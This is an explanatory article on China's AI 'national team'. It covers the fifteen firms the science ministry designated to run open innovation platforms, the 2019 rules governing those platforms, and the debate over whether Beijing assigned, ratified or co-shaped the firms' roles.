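# China's AI "national team": the designated open innovation platforms and the dispute over who set the firms' roles

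## What the science ministry designated, and on what terms

China's "AI national team" (*guojiadui*) is the informal name for fifteen technology companies that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) designated between November 2017 and August 2019. Each company is responsible for running a "national new generation AI open innovation platform", a set of AI tools, data, models and services that it opens to other developers, in one field of AI. For example, the search-engine company Baidu's platform covers autonomous driving, and the smartphone maker Xiaomi's covers smart homes. The nickname does not mean that the state owns the companies.

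Observers disagree about who set the firms' roles. On the allocation view, the central state decided which firm would lead which field. On the ratification view, the state gave official status to positions that firms had already won. On the collaboration view, which lies between these two, the state and firms shaped the arrangement together, and the state steered mostly through incentives and minority stakes. Any test of the three views has to start from the ministry's announcements and published rules, which are narrower and more ambiguous than the nickname "national team" suggests.

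### The plan behind the platforms

The scheme goes back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The council wanted China to match the world's advanced level in AI by 2020, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. The industry was to pass 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030, when China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

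In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), platforms take up one heading in a long list of tasks. The council wanted five kinds of supporting platform, including ones for open-source hardware and software, autonomous unmanned systems, and basic data and security testing. Separately, it called for support for "key backbone enterprises" that would build open-source platforms and so help smaller AI firms grow. It named no company, and its five kinds of platform do not closely match the fields that MOST later attached to firms.

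Both sides of the later dispute can find support in the plan. Under the heading "Market-Dominant", the council left the choice of technical route to companies and kept planning, policy support and regulation for the government. Under another heading, it praised the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings. It also placed the office that would carry out the plan inside MOST, which is why the ministry issued the list under a cabinet plan.

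### Three rounds, fifteen firms

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) named the first four firms on 15 November 2017, at a meeting to launch the major research project under the national AI development plan. USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China, reported in *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* that the ministry announced platforms "based on" Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Wan Gang, then the minister, told the meeting that the government should highlight the main role of enterprises.

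SenseTime, a computer-vision company, followed in 2018, announcing that the ministry had "officially entrusted" it with a platform for intelligent vision. The largest round came on 29 August 2019, when MOST added ten firms at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to Zhao (2019), *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform*, in the business news outlet Caixin. The table below takes the sub-domains of those ten firms from EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI*, and some of the sub-domains' official names from International Business Daily's *Leading the Transition of New and Old Driving Forces*.

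| Firm | Main business | Sub-domain | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Internet search | Autonomous driving | November 2017 |
| Alibaba (cloud division) | E-commerce and cloud computing | Smart cities ("city brain") | November 2017 |
| Tencent | Messaging and games | Medical imaging | November 2017 |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | Intelligent voice | November 2017 |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | Intelligent vision | 2018 |
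| Yitu | Computer vision | Visual computing | August 2019 |
| MiningLamp | Data analysis | Marketing intelligence | August 2019 |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment | Basic software and hardware | August 2019 |
| Ping An | Insurance and finance | Inclusive finance | August 2019 |
| Hikvision | Surveillance cameras | Video perception | August 2019 |
| JD.com | E-commerce | Smart supply chains | August 2019 |
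| Megvii | Computer vision | Image perception | August 2019 |
| Qihoo 360 | Internet security | Cybersecurity ("security brain") | August 2019 |
| TAL Education | Tutoring | Smart education | August 2019 |
| Xiaomi | Smartphones and appliances | Smart homes | August 2019 |

MOST issued the list. Yicai Global's *Huawei, Xiaomi and Other Chinese Firms to Give Public Access* reported the 2019 list as a MOST release, and MOST signed the rules. Writers often attribute the list to the State Council, probably because the council issued the plan that the platforms serve, and EqualOcean attributes it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The attribution matters for the allocation view because, although the State Council approved a plan that included platforms, there is no sign that it approved the pairing of any firm with any field.

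MIIT, the industry ministry, ran its own selection in 2018, which the press also called a "national team". It named 17 priority areas, from intelligent vehicles to neural network chips, and intended to choose no more than three companies in each and give them "great support and promotion", according to South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’*. This allowed up to 51 winners, including rivals in the same area. MOST's scheme has one platform per field, at least in principle, so evidence about one selection is of little use for understanding the other.

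### How the ministry chose

No public record has come to light of how MOST picked the first five, or SenseTime the next year. USITO gave the names and fields from the November 2017 meeting but no procedure. Meng and Dai, in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*, reported a ministry notice under which the four firms would draw on their respective strengths. Baidu and iFlytek confirmed to them that they were on the team. Neither account mentions an application, a shortlist or a panel, and nor does SenseTime's announcement. It is therefore unclear whether Baidu asked for autonomous driving or was assigned it. The wording of the press coverage ("recruits", "tasked with") doesn't settle the question, because the reporters chose those verbs themselves.

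China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued rules for the platforms on 1 August 2019, about twenty months after naming the first ones. *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019) sets out who may apply, who decides and what a platform must do in return.

An applicant chooses "a clear-cut, concrete AI sub-domain" and fills in a form. It then either recommends itself or gets a recommendation from its province's science and technology department. MOST convenes a panel of generalists and specialists to examine the application. The generalists come from the advisory group of the national AI research project and from the people in charge of existing platforms. The specialists are mainly people who have helped draw up guidelines for major state projects. The panel reads the application, hears a report from the applicant, and considers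 the logic of the concept, the applicant's capabilities, the feasibility of the plan and the likely results of the open service. The ministry then selects the winners, taking into account the panel's opinion and "the overall arrangements for new generation AI technology", and announces them.

Companies already on the list can thus help judge who joins it. In August 2019 the head of SenseTime's platform would have been eligible to review three other machine vision companies. It is unclear whether that happened.

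The announcement of the ten new firms came only 28 days after the guidance, and in that time applicants would have had to write their plans and the experts to meet and report. MOST may have managed this, or it may have begun taking applications before it published the rules. The guidance is therefore good evidence of the procedure the ministry wanted from then on, but weaker evidence of how it chose those ten firms.

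### What a platform owes

To qualify, an applicant needs outstanding technology and influence in its industry, the capacity to serve outside developers quickly, and an open-service mechanism that others can review. It must also commit to sustained investment of money, staff and infrastructure. Research institutes and universities may take part, though the ministry expects leading companies to drive the work.

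The firm then has four tasks:

- to carry out research in its sub-domain, from basic theory to software and hardware, together with universities and other companies;
- to spread the results and turn them into applications;
- to provide open, shared services, which include standard test datasets, models, middleware and algorithm packages that developers can reach through an open interface;
- to guide small and medium-sized companies and individual developers, who should be able to develop and test products on the platform.

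Each firm has to provide most of the money for its platform. China's Ministry of Science and Technology promised to "actively support" the platforms and asked provinces for supportive policies, but it named no sum. It also allowed firms to license their results or charge for use of the technology, so an "open" platform need not be free. The guidance does not mention access to public data or government projects, which some analysts associate with the designation.

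The formal supervision requirements are light. Each firm writes an annual summary, which the provincial department examines and passes to MOST, and the firm reports important matters separately. The ministry set no numerical targets or fixed term, and it asked the firms themselves to "explore" ways of evaluating how their platforms perform.

Perhaps the most consequential rule is that MOST in principle builds only one platform for each sub-domain, and the sub-domains should differ clearly from one another. A layman would struggle to distinguish some of those already on the roster, such as SenseTime's intelligent vision, Yitu's visual computing, Megvii's image perception and Hikvision's video perception. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (November 2019) noted the overlaps. Because the applicant proposes the sub-domain, a company that finds one taken can describe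 its work a little differently and apply for another, so a title's exclusivity depends on how narrowly the ministry lets applicants define their sub-domains.

### Assignment or application?

Much in the guidance suggests that applying is voluntary. Applicants must be "willing to provide public innovation services". They choose the sub-domain, may apply without any official's backing, and pay most of the costs. Two of the scheme's four principles are that "companies are the actors" and that the platforms should run on market lines.

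Other clauses read more like the terms of a state appointment. The sub-domain must fall within the key tasks of the 2017 plan, so the firm chooses from a range the state has set. Each sub-domain has only one platform, so the title gives a firm a position that other good firms in the sub-domain cannot hold at the same time, as they could a certificate of quality. MOST also weighs its own overall arrangements alongside the experts' opinion, so it can pass over a strong application that does not fit those arrangements.

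The word "entrusted", used throughout the English version and SenseTime's announcement, sounds more like an order from above than the Chinese term in the guidance, *yituo danwei*, which means roughly the unit on which a project relies. USITO's "based on" probably translates the same verb.

From August 2019, the formal procedure was for firms to compete for near-exclusive places in fields of national priority. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the allocation view in which Beijing assigns a field to a firm that has not asked for it. But officials could still have encouraged a favoured firm to apply, which would not appear in the paperwork.

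Under the guidance, MOST will close a platform if the firm can no longer carry out its duties or if the platform has a negative effect on society. The translator's introduction to the English version, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a broader power than the guidance supports, saying the ministry can shut down any platform "at any time for any reason". *AI development plan draws map for innovation* (Zhang 2019), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes the second ground more narrowly than the guidance does, as "severe negative impact".

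The introduction overstates the text, but not without some basis. The guidance does not define "negative effect on society" or provide for a hearing, a notice period or an appeal, so a ministry that wanted to get rid of a platform could probably find a reason, though it would still have to give one of the two permitted. It is also unclear what closure would involve, since the company has built the service and mostly paid for it. MOST could plainly withdraw the national title, but the guidance does not address whether it could also make a company switch off its software.

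### The scheme since 2019

The scheme was still open to applicants in November 2019, according to DigiChina. No known later notice from MOST adds a technology company to the fifteen. China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator, comes closest to being a sixteenth member. In its report for 2022, it listed a national AI open innovation platform among the facilities it was building, but named neither a sub-domain nor a sponsoring ministry.

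The latest clear sign of MOST using the roster dates from August 2022, when the ministry began to support demonstration projects for AI and wanted the platform companies to play a full part in them. *科技部首批支持建设十个人工智能示范应用场景* (2022), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, listed ten settings for these projects, including smart farms, ports, mines and courts. Four of the ten (autonomous driving, smart education, smart homes and smart supply chains) have practically the same names as sub-domains on the roster.

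In February 2023 MOST invited applications for platforms in public computing power, meaning centres that offer other organisations the processing capacity to train and run AI. More than sixty centres competed, according to China Daily's *Dalian AI computing center wins national recognition* (2023). MOST approved nine and gave sixteen more, including the national supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou, preparatory status (孙, 2023, *国家超算郑州中心获批筹建“嵩山”人工智能公共算力开放创新平台*). Many centres in different cities now held the same kind of title for the same kind of service, so the rule of one platform per field had in effect lapsed for this branch of the scheme.

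There is no known notice that MOST has closed any of the original fifteen platforms, withdrawn a title, or renewed or ended the roster. The roster's formal standing in 2025 and 2026 is uncertain. The lack of a closure notice is weak evidence that all fifteen still operate, because the firms send their annual reports to the ministry and the guidance does not require anyone to publish them.

The term "open innovation platform" remained in use after the roster dropped out of the news. In July 2025 China Mobile took the lead in AI Huanxin, which China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) described as a major national open innovation platform. Ministries including the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees central state enterprises, guide the platform, and it pools the resources of those enterprises with private firms and researchers.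 Despite the name, it appears to be a separate venture. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was still inviting entries for AI innovation tasks in November 2025. Under its *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), provincial authorities and central state enterprises recommend projects on the principle that the government guides and companies volunteer.

Provinces have also borrowed the model. Guangxi, a region on the Vietnamese border, issued its own rules on 13 June 2025. Guangxi Department of Science and Technology's *广西人工智能开放创新平台建设工作指引* (2025) echoes whole phrases from MOST's 2019 text. Applicants nominate themselves or find a local sponsor, experts review them, and the department selects the winners, which report every year. But Guangxi's rules are more specific than MOST's. A company that wants to lead a joint innovation centre, one of the region's three types of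 platform, should normally have annual revenue of at least 100 million yuan and thirty full-time researchers. The public has five working days to object to a proposed list. A successful platform can receive a plaque and up to 10 million yuan in research project funding over three years. The rules do not limit each sub-domain to one platform.

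## The case that Beijing assigned each firm its role

With no public record of how MOST chose the first five firms, the allocation view relies heavily on what people at one of them said afterwards. Gregory Allen, an American analyst of AI and national security, went to China four times in the second half of 2018 and met officials, military researchers and company executives. He set out his conclusions in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The Chinese government, he wrote, had announced that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime were officially the country's "AI Champions". (He dated the announcement to 2018, though MOST had named the first four in November 2017.)

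SenseTime executives told Allen that the title gave the five companies privileged positions in setting national technical standards. They also said the government intended it to reassure the companies that state-owned enterprises would not compete with them.

The first of these could be worth a lot of money. A technical standard is a shared specification that lets different makers' products work together, and a company whose patents are essential to one can charge everybody who follows it. Allen gives the example of Qualcomm, an American chip designer whose patents no device on a CDMA mobile network could avoid. A company that helps to write the national standard for face recognition can favour the methods it already uses. According to Biometric Update's *SenseTime CEO says technical standards critical for AI industry growth*, SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, argued in 2018 that national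 standards based on an expert panel's specifications would let companies compete on a level playing field. But a company with a privileged place in drafting those standards would have an advantage over its competitors.

The second benefit matters more for the allocation view, because it implies that Beijing could have kept AI development for the state but chose to let private firms in, on terms it set. Allen quotes Bing Xu, a co-founder of SenseTime, who said in December 2018 that the company was "very lucky" to be private and working on such a technology. Xu said governments had historically kept nuclear and rocket technology to themselves and not trusted private companies with it. Benjamin Larsen, who wrote DigiChina's 2019 account of the scheme, likewise wrote that China had traditionally reserved partnerships involving strategic assets and sensitive information for state-owned enterprises.

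Allen thought the firms had to cooperate extensively with China's national security community in return for their titles. Several executives told him that they felt much more oversight and pressure from the central government. But he also wrote that essentially all major Chinese technology firms cooperate with the military and the security services, and that the law requires it. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law applies to any organisation or citizen, so companies without a title owe the same help. Allen does not show that the five champions cooperated more than other firms, so cooperation may be a condition of doing business in China rather than of holding the title.

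### How far the interviews go

SenseTime's executives were well placed to know what officials had promised. The company's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, sat front and centre when Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in 2018, according to The Wire China's *China's former AI giant has faded out of the picture* (2025). But the executives also had a reason to exaggerate the title's importance, because Xu was presenting the company to potential investors in Hong Kong in November 2018, and investors like to hear that a company has state support. Allen reports no confirmation from the other four champions or from the ministry.

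Even if the executives were entirely right, they were describing what the title brought. They did not tell Allen who had proposed SenseTime for intelligent vision, or whether anyone had considered another firm. An assurance about state-owned rivals divides the work between the state and private sectors, but it doesn't explain why medical imaging went to Tencent and smart cities to Alibaba, and it offers no protection from private competitors.

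The assurance also does not seem to have lasted, at least as a broad promise to keep state companies out of AI. In August 2019, six months after Allen's paper, MOST gave titles to three more machine vision companies, including Hikvision, whose controlling shareholder is a state-owned electronics group. By July 2025 the state-owned operator China Mobile was leading AI Huanxin, which China Daily described as a major national platform. Officials may still have given SenseTime the assurance in 2018, perhaps only for its own narrow field.

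### Steering by access

The best argument for the allocation view is probably that a government can influence what a company does without ordering it, by controlling something the company needs. Larsen's account contains the material for this argument.

He wrote that members of the team received national and local government support and access to regional projects and related public data. He listed what the authorities were opening to each of the first five firms: space to test autonomous vehicles for Baidu, city infrastructure to monitor and upgrade for Alibaba, public medical data for Tencent, the judicial system for iFlytek and surveillance systems for SenseTime. Some of this was already visible in projects. Tencent's medical platform, Miying, worked with a Shenzhen hospital centre to screen residents remotely for eye problems caused by diabetes, and iFlytek was helping the Shanghai courts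 upgrade how they handled cases under a scheme called Project 206.

Suppose iFlytek could assign its speech engineers to work on either court hearings or call centres. Without the courts' cooperation, the court project has few recordings to learn from and no customer. If the courts cooperate, it has both, and iFlytek can expect a better return from it than before. If the company takes the opportunity, its software improves by training on recordings that rivals cannot get, which makes iFlytek the obvious supplier for the next court. After a few years, it has specialised in a field that officials wanted somebody to develop, although nobody told it to and it followed its own commercial interest throughout. Larsen describes the general effect as private firms' capabilities being "nudged closer" to the government's long-term visions.

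The argument is strongest where the state controls something a firm cannot buy elsewhere, such as roads, courts, police cameras and, to a large extent, public hospitals. Larsen's list covers only the first five firms, and the argument is weaker for many of the firms that joined in 2019. Xiaomi learns about smart homes from the people who buy its appliances, and MiningLamp's marketing software depends mainly on commercial data.

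There is good evidence that access to government data can change what Chinese AI firms produce. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied facial recognition companies that won contracts from public security agencies. They used each agency's capacity to collect surveillance video to estimate how much data came with its contracts. Compared with data-scarce contracts, data-rich ones led firms to develop substantially more commercial software, so the effect reached products for private customers as well as those for the police.

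However, Beraja and colleagues studied procurement contracts, not the titles MOST awarded. Agencies other than MOST held most of the video, and nearly everything on Larsen's list is also outside the ministry's hands. Cities control their roads and traffic systems, and hospitals hold medical records. Larsen called the approach "experimental, gradual, and decentralized". If access steers firms, then local bodies do much of the steering, whereas the allocation view is about the central state. MOST could encourage a city to favour a designated firm, but it could not give that firm access to a hospital's records just by designating it.

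It is also unclear how much of the access came with the title. Larsen presents his list as what official support "implies", and the 2019 guidance promises no such access. Cheng and Lim's *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025), which studies the state's dealings with firms including Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, found that contracts and regulations tightly control how companies may use government data, and that companies often rely on synthetic, public or proprietary data instead. A defender could reply that scarce access gives Beijing more leverage than plentiful access. That is true as long as the firms need the data, but the leverage weakens as they become able to do without it.

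### Other readings of the scheme as state direction

Chinese state media used the term "national team" themselves. In November 2017 Guo, in *AI 'national team' to boost technological development in China*, reported for the state broadcaster CGTN that MOST had "identified" four companies as the national team, and listed the field of each. Many foreign analysts saw the scheme as typical of Chinese industrial policy. Ives and Holzmann, of the Berlin think tank MERICS, wrote in 2018 of a "top-down approach" in the AI industry, which put huge sums of money and large numbers of workers into a chosen goal and accepted that some would be wasted. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, quotes them to disagree with them, and names several other writers who used the same label.

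The passage that Zeng quotes is about the industry as a whole, and a government can mobilise an industry without choosing each firm's place in it. Zenglein and Kärnfelt (2018), also at MERICS, saw a top-down approach gaining momentum in AI too. In *MERICS Economic Indicators*, they counted 18 provinces and municipalities with plans for the industry by mid-April 2018, and the combined targets of those plans were well above the national ones. A planner dividing up a national target would not normally assign more than the total, so this looks more like local governments rushing in with Beijing's encouragement than a division of labour that Beijing designed.

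Major Richard Uber, an American officer, argues that Beijing began naming lead companies because its policies promoted more AI topics than the government could easily manage. His monograph for the US government's National Intelligence University, *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, uses evidence up to the end of 2020 and counts the team among the signs that the Communist Party was "increasingly leveraging private companies to drive innovation". In Uber's account, the lead companies act almost as deputies of the state. They recommend plans for projects, infrastructure and training, often working with several ministries, and are responsible for building up smaller firms in their sector as well as for their own profits.

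This is a plausible account of what officials hoped to get from the scheme, but a weaker explanation of how they chose the firms. The long list of topics Uber has in mind is the industry ministry's 17 priority areas, which came out in 2018, after MOST had named the first four companies. The list can't have prompted their selection, though the problem of too many projects may well predate it. Uber also calls private entrepreneurs the primary driving force behind innovation in China. According to a disclaimer, his views are not official American policy.

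His remark that the companies recommend plans raises a further complication, because the firms were advising the planners. The government set up a strategic advisory commission to support the 2017 plan, and The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) listed all four firms in MOST's first round (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek) and the chip start-up Horizon Robotics among the companies whose experts sat on it. Officials probably heard what the four firms wanted before assigning them fields. But Horizon Robotics never received a platform, so the ministry did not give one to every company on the commission.

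### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Recent versions of the argument emphasise conditions more than assignments. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era" of state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation, in which central and local initiatives mobilised resources across ministries, local governments and technology firms. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, about a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, goes further, arguing that companies must now align with missions defined by the Party to get privileged access to capital, contracts and state data. Firms in major state projects must also contribute intellectual property to national pools.

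This is steering by access again, on a larger scale and with more law behind it. But the leading example is DeepSeek, a model developer that was never on MOST's roster and that state media promoted as an example to follow only after it was famous. In a February 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Stefanie Kam wrote that AI start-ups were increasingly "positioned as 'national champions'" and treated as instruments of industrial upgrading. Her examples include chip companies that are raising money on the stock market, and she mentions no ministry that assigned them a field. The phrase "national champion" has been used more loosely since 2017, and the treatment of today's champions is weak evidence of how MOST filled its list.

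Defenders can also point out that Beijing has tightened its control of science policy. In March 2023 it created a Central Science and Technology Commission, whose directives MOST now carries out. But *(Re)Centralization* (2024), a joint paper by IGCC, a University of California institute, and MERICS, a Berlin think tank, calls this a big change from the previous four decades, when local governments had wide autonomy. If so, the system that produced the roster in 2017–19 was looser than the present one, which is therefore a poor guide to how it worked.

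Perhaps the most careful recent version of this case is American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay from summer 2026. It describes a central government that "orchestrates" AI through funding, infrastructure and standards. For example, a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan requires provinces to contribute their own money, which gives local officials a reason to pursue Beijing's priorities. In one case the state did assign roles. Since 2022 the national planning agency has directed demand for computing from the coast to energy-rich western provinces, through eight designated hubs. Yet even by this account, the provinces with useful specialities "did not receive instructions from Beijing specifying their function". They specialised in what their resources and existing industries suited them for. The essay is about provinces, but companies could have found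 their fields in the same way.

### What defenders can answer

The most obvious objection to the allocation view is that firms apply for platforms and choose their own sub-domains. Defenders have a good answer for the first five firms, which MOST had already named when it published the guidance setting out that procedure. Allen's interviews also predate the guidance, so they are weak evidence about the ten later firms but some of the only testimony about the first five. For the later firms, defenders can fall back on the ministry's power to weigh its own "overall arrangements" before it selects a firm.

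Those who think Beijing assigned the roles can also say that the absence of a written order proves little, since officials can steer firms by granting access without issuing one. This is fair, but it makes the view harder to test. Opening the courts to iFlytek would look much the same whether officials were drawing the company into legal work or rewarding it for work it already wanted to do. To tell the two apart, one would need an example of a firm that changed direction because the state offered it a title or gave it access. Neither Allen nor Larsen names one, and Larsen thought the platforms would probably have appeared without central planning.

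## The case that Beijing endorsed existing work, and the view in between

In his 2019 account for DigiChina, Larsen judged that the platforms "would likely have taken place regardless of central planning" because they resembled what leading AI companies were building in other countries.

The comparison is fair. Google and Facebook both gave away their deep-learning frameworks, the basic software developers use to build and train AI models. A company that does this gains outside developers who learn its tools and make products that fit them. Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Alibaba's XDL are frameworks of the same kind, so these two companies had commercial reasons to offer much of what MOST asks of a platform, such as shared tools and open interfaces. Those reasons explain why Baidu would open up its software, but not why it was designated for autonomous driving rather than, say, speech.

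Larsen still called the scheme "a new approach" to AI policy. In his account, leading companies were becoming "regulatory stakeholders" that helped write the standards other firms would follow, a role that could be new even if the platforms already existed.

Other analysts had already argued that Beijing was endorsing existing work when it chose the first four firms. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay published three months after MOST named the firms, lists their four fields and comments that "[n]one of these are new initiatives". It adds that officials seemed keen to take the credit. On this account, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent showed deference to the 2017 plan while continuing projects they had already begun.

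### What the provincial plans show

Jinghan Zeng argues more broadly that the 2017 plan itself raised existing local initiatives to the national level. Zeng describes a common pattern in Chinese policy, in which local governments try something at their own risk and the central government adopts what works. The city of Wuxi, for example, offered incentives to attract Chinese entrepreneurs back from abroad. Other cities copied Wuxi, and Beijing later made such policies national.

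Zeng cites a Chinese industry report that counted 11 AI plans from ten provincial-level governments in 2015 and nine from seven in 2016. Some governments published plans in both years, so the 20 plans came from 14 governments. All 14 published further plans after the State Council issued its own in July 2017. Zeng thinks many of these were old plans that the provinces had renamed in the hope of getting central government money.

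The count suggests that many provinces wanted an AI industry before the cabinet made AI a national strategy. But Beijing had addressed the subject before its 2017 plan. Four central bodies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and New America's list of policy documents goes back to Made in China 2025, a State Council programme of May 2015 that covered smart manufacturing and robotics. Zeng cites Guangdong as a province that moved early, but it published its plan for "intelligent manufacturing" in February 2016, nine months after that programme, and so may have been following Beijing. Zeng can reply that the earliest provincial AI plans date from 2009, although a few early plans are weaker evidence than 20.

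His second figure, on coordination, is that 11 provinces set targets for their core AI industries that added up to 344 billion yuan, against a national target of 150 billion for 2020. The targets for Shanghai (100 billion) and Sichuan (50 billion) alone add up to the national target. Hunan's target was for 2021 and Zhejiang's for 2022, but the total is far above 150 billion even without them.

Like the 2018 count by Zenglein and Kärnfelt, the figure suggests that Beijing was not dividing up the national target. But it doesn't show who moved first, because the provinces announced these targets after the national one. It may not show much about the provinces' real intentions either. A Chinese AI expert told Zeng that there was no "pass line" for such targets, and that the size of the industry depended on how one counted it. One widely cited estimate put the whole country's core AI industry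 at only 57 billion yuan in 2019.

Both figures are about provinces, and Zeng uses "bottom-up" to mean ideas that pass from local governments to the central one. He does not discuss MOST's platforms. Applying his argument to them would require showing that each firm was already strong in its field and that the ministry chose it for that reason. Zeng partly supports the first point by arguing that profit-seeking private companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, drive Chinese AI.

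The second point depends on the ministry's motives, for which there is only indirect evidence. According to Zeng, four central agencies were competing to manage AI policy, and one commentator saw the 2017 plan as MOST's bid for more power. New America describes MOST as a relatively small ministry. A reasonable guess is that a small ministry in such a contest needs results quickly, and that an easy way to get them is to put its name on what famous companies are already doing.

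The one good example of a central body following the lead of a province and a company comes from drone delivery. Cheng and Lim recount that JD.com signed a cooperation agreement with Shaanxi province in 2015 and began testing drone deliveries there in 2017 with provincial approval. In 2018 the national aviation regulator named JD.com the lead company for a drone logistics pilot in Shaanxi. This shows that central bodies sometimes ratify a position a firm has already built, but not whether MOST did the same when it gave JD.com the platform for smart supply chains a year later.

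### Fifteen firms instead of two or three

In *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (2022), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, begins by treating AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving for a long time and has uses in many industries, but it benefits them only when they change how they work. A factory gained little from electricity until it had reorganised its machines around electric motors.

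When Chinese planners want to secure an industry, Ding writes, they often back two or three main firms until these reach a certain production capacity. That can work for aircraft, where a few companies can make the whole product and need to protect their secrets, but it doesn't suit AI, because no small group of firms can supply every industry that might use it. Even a company with excellent general algorithms has to work with the organisations that hold the data it lacks, such as a hospital's scans or a factory's fault records. On this argument, a sensible policy would spread tools and information widely and connect AI developers with their users.

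Ding sees the national team's growth from four firms to fifteen as a move towards "more inclusivity". He thinks the application procedure in the 2019 guidance lowered the barrier for small and medium-sized firms. He also argues that no company will dominate its sub-domain, because other members of the team compete in it.

The number of champions is weaker evidence for Ding's view than it seems. MOST's rule was one platform per sub-domain, so counted by field it was more selective than the planners Ding contrasts it with, even if an industry normally has two or three champions and AI has fifteen. Small firms also didn't benefit much as applicants. The guidance required influence in the industry, and the ten firms that joined in 2019 included Huawei, Ping An, JD.com and Xiaomi. Small firms were mostly meant to gain as users of the platforms.

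Ding's argument also doesn't fully support the ratification view. He explains why a government might want many firms, but a central planner could want the same thing and assign fifteen roles instead of three. His wording leaves open whether the ministry assigned the roles or endorsed existing work. He writes that Xiaomi was a leader in smart home devices, so it made sense that MOST would "charge it with" building the AI ecosystem in that field. As the ratification view would have it, Xiaomi was chosen for its existing strength, but the ministry still made the choice.

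One of Ding's cases supports the ratification view more directly. CloudWalk was among China's four leading computer vision companies and got much of its funding from state-backed funds. Industry observers noted that this background could help it win projects related to national security, and it helped write facial recognition standards at several levels. Ding repeats a description of CloudWalk as a member of the national team, but it is not among the fifteen firms MOST designated. Its rivals SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu all are. If Beijing had been assigning fields to the firms closest to it, CloudWalk would have been an obvious choice. However, CloudWalk may not have applied, and the state-controlled Hikvision did receive a designation.

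Ding calls his findings preliminary and allows that other trends could outweigh them. Ding (2023) warned in a shorter version of the argument, *China’s Uncharacteristic Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development*, that openness may conflict with other government priorities, such as national control and security.

### When the title follows the success

Even if the ratification view is right about all fifteen firms, and MOST gave each one a field in which it was already strong, the designation could still have changed what the firms did next.

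Cheng and Lim give a reason to expect this. The Party judges local officials partly on how well they advance national priorities, and AI has become one of them. An official might have to choose between two suppliers of traffic software, only one of which has a national title for smart cities. Choosing the titled firm is easier to defend if the project fails, and it shows support for Beijing's plans. If enough officials reason this way, the firm wins more contracts and puts more engineers into traffic software than it otherwise would have. It might even stay in a field it would have left. In this example, the state helped entrench a position the firm already had.

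Supporters of the ratification view can accept all this, since their claim is about how the ministry chose the firms on its list. They can add that a title carries only light duties. But Zeng goes further and argues that foreign analysts vastly exaggerate Beijing's capacity to coordinate companies towards a single goal. To support that argument with the platforms, he would have to show both that the titles came after the firms had begun the work and that they had little effect.

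The phrase "existing work" also only partly fits the later firms. They had to apply with a plan, so MOST was approving what a company promised to do as well as what it had done.

Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, makes a related criticism in his review of Zeng's book *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* (Creemers 2023). He finds the case for a decentralised process convincing but thinks Zeng is too inclined to treat top-down and bottom-up as alternatives. Large policies in China, he writes, often develop as a "call and response" between the centre and the localities. Creemers was writing about local governments, but the description suits companies too. A firm's success may attract a title, which attracts contracts, which lead the firm to invest more, so whether the firm or the state appears to lead depends on where the account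 starts. Creemers also saw signs that digital policy was becoming more centralised, and wondered how long Zeng's argument would hold.

### The state as investor, regulator and customer

The collaboration view starts from this back-and-forth. Pangyue Cheng and Ernest Lim, legal scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, give the fullest version of it. They read company constitutions, annual reports, procurement contracts and policy documents, and interviewed a few people in the industry. The firms they studied include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, JD.com, Yitu, Huawei, iFlytek and Ping An, all on MOST's roster.

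Cheng and Lim first examine the state as an investor. State bodies owned an average of 6.17% of each of the fifteen designated firms in December 2024, but ten of the firms had no state shareholding, and Hikvision's 41.6% accounted for nearly half of the combined total. Cheng and Lim write that the state owns shares in three of the firms, but their table shows five, including a 23.72% stake in Yitu. They also describe iFlytek and Ping An as controlled by state-backed shareholders in one place and as not controlled by the state in another. Still, most of the fifteen are plainly not state companies.

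A minority stake can still bring influence. Some years before MOST named iFlytek, the state-owned China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of the firm. China Mobile gained a seat on the board and a place for its nominee on a new committee advising on long-term strategy, major investments and research. In return, it promised not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. In other firms the state uses "golden shares", stakes of about 1% that carry special rights such as a veto over important decisions. A fund under China's internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba.

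The iFlytek deal complicates the view that Beijing endorsed existing work. iFlytek may well have been the natural choice for intelligent voice by 2017, but a state company had already been its partner in voice technology for years. If MOST endorsed the position iFlytek already held, another part of the state had helped build that position.

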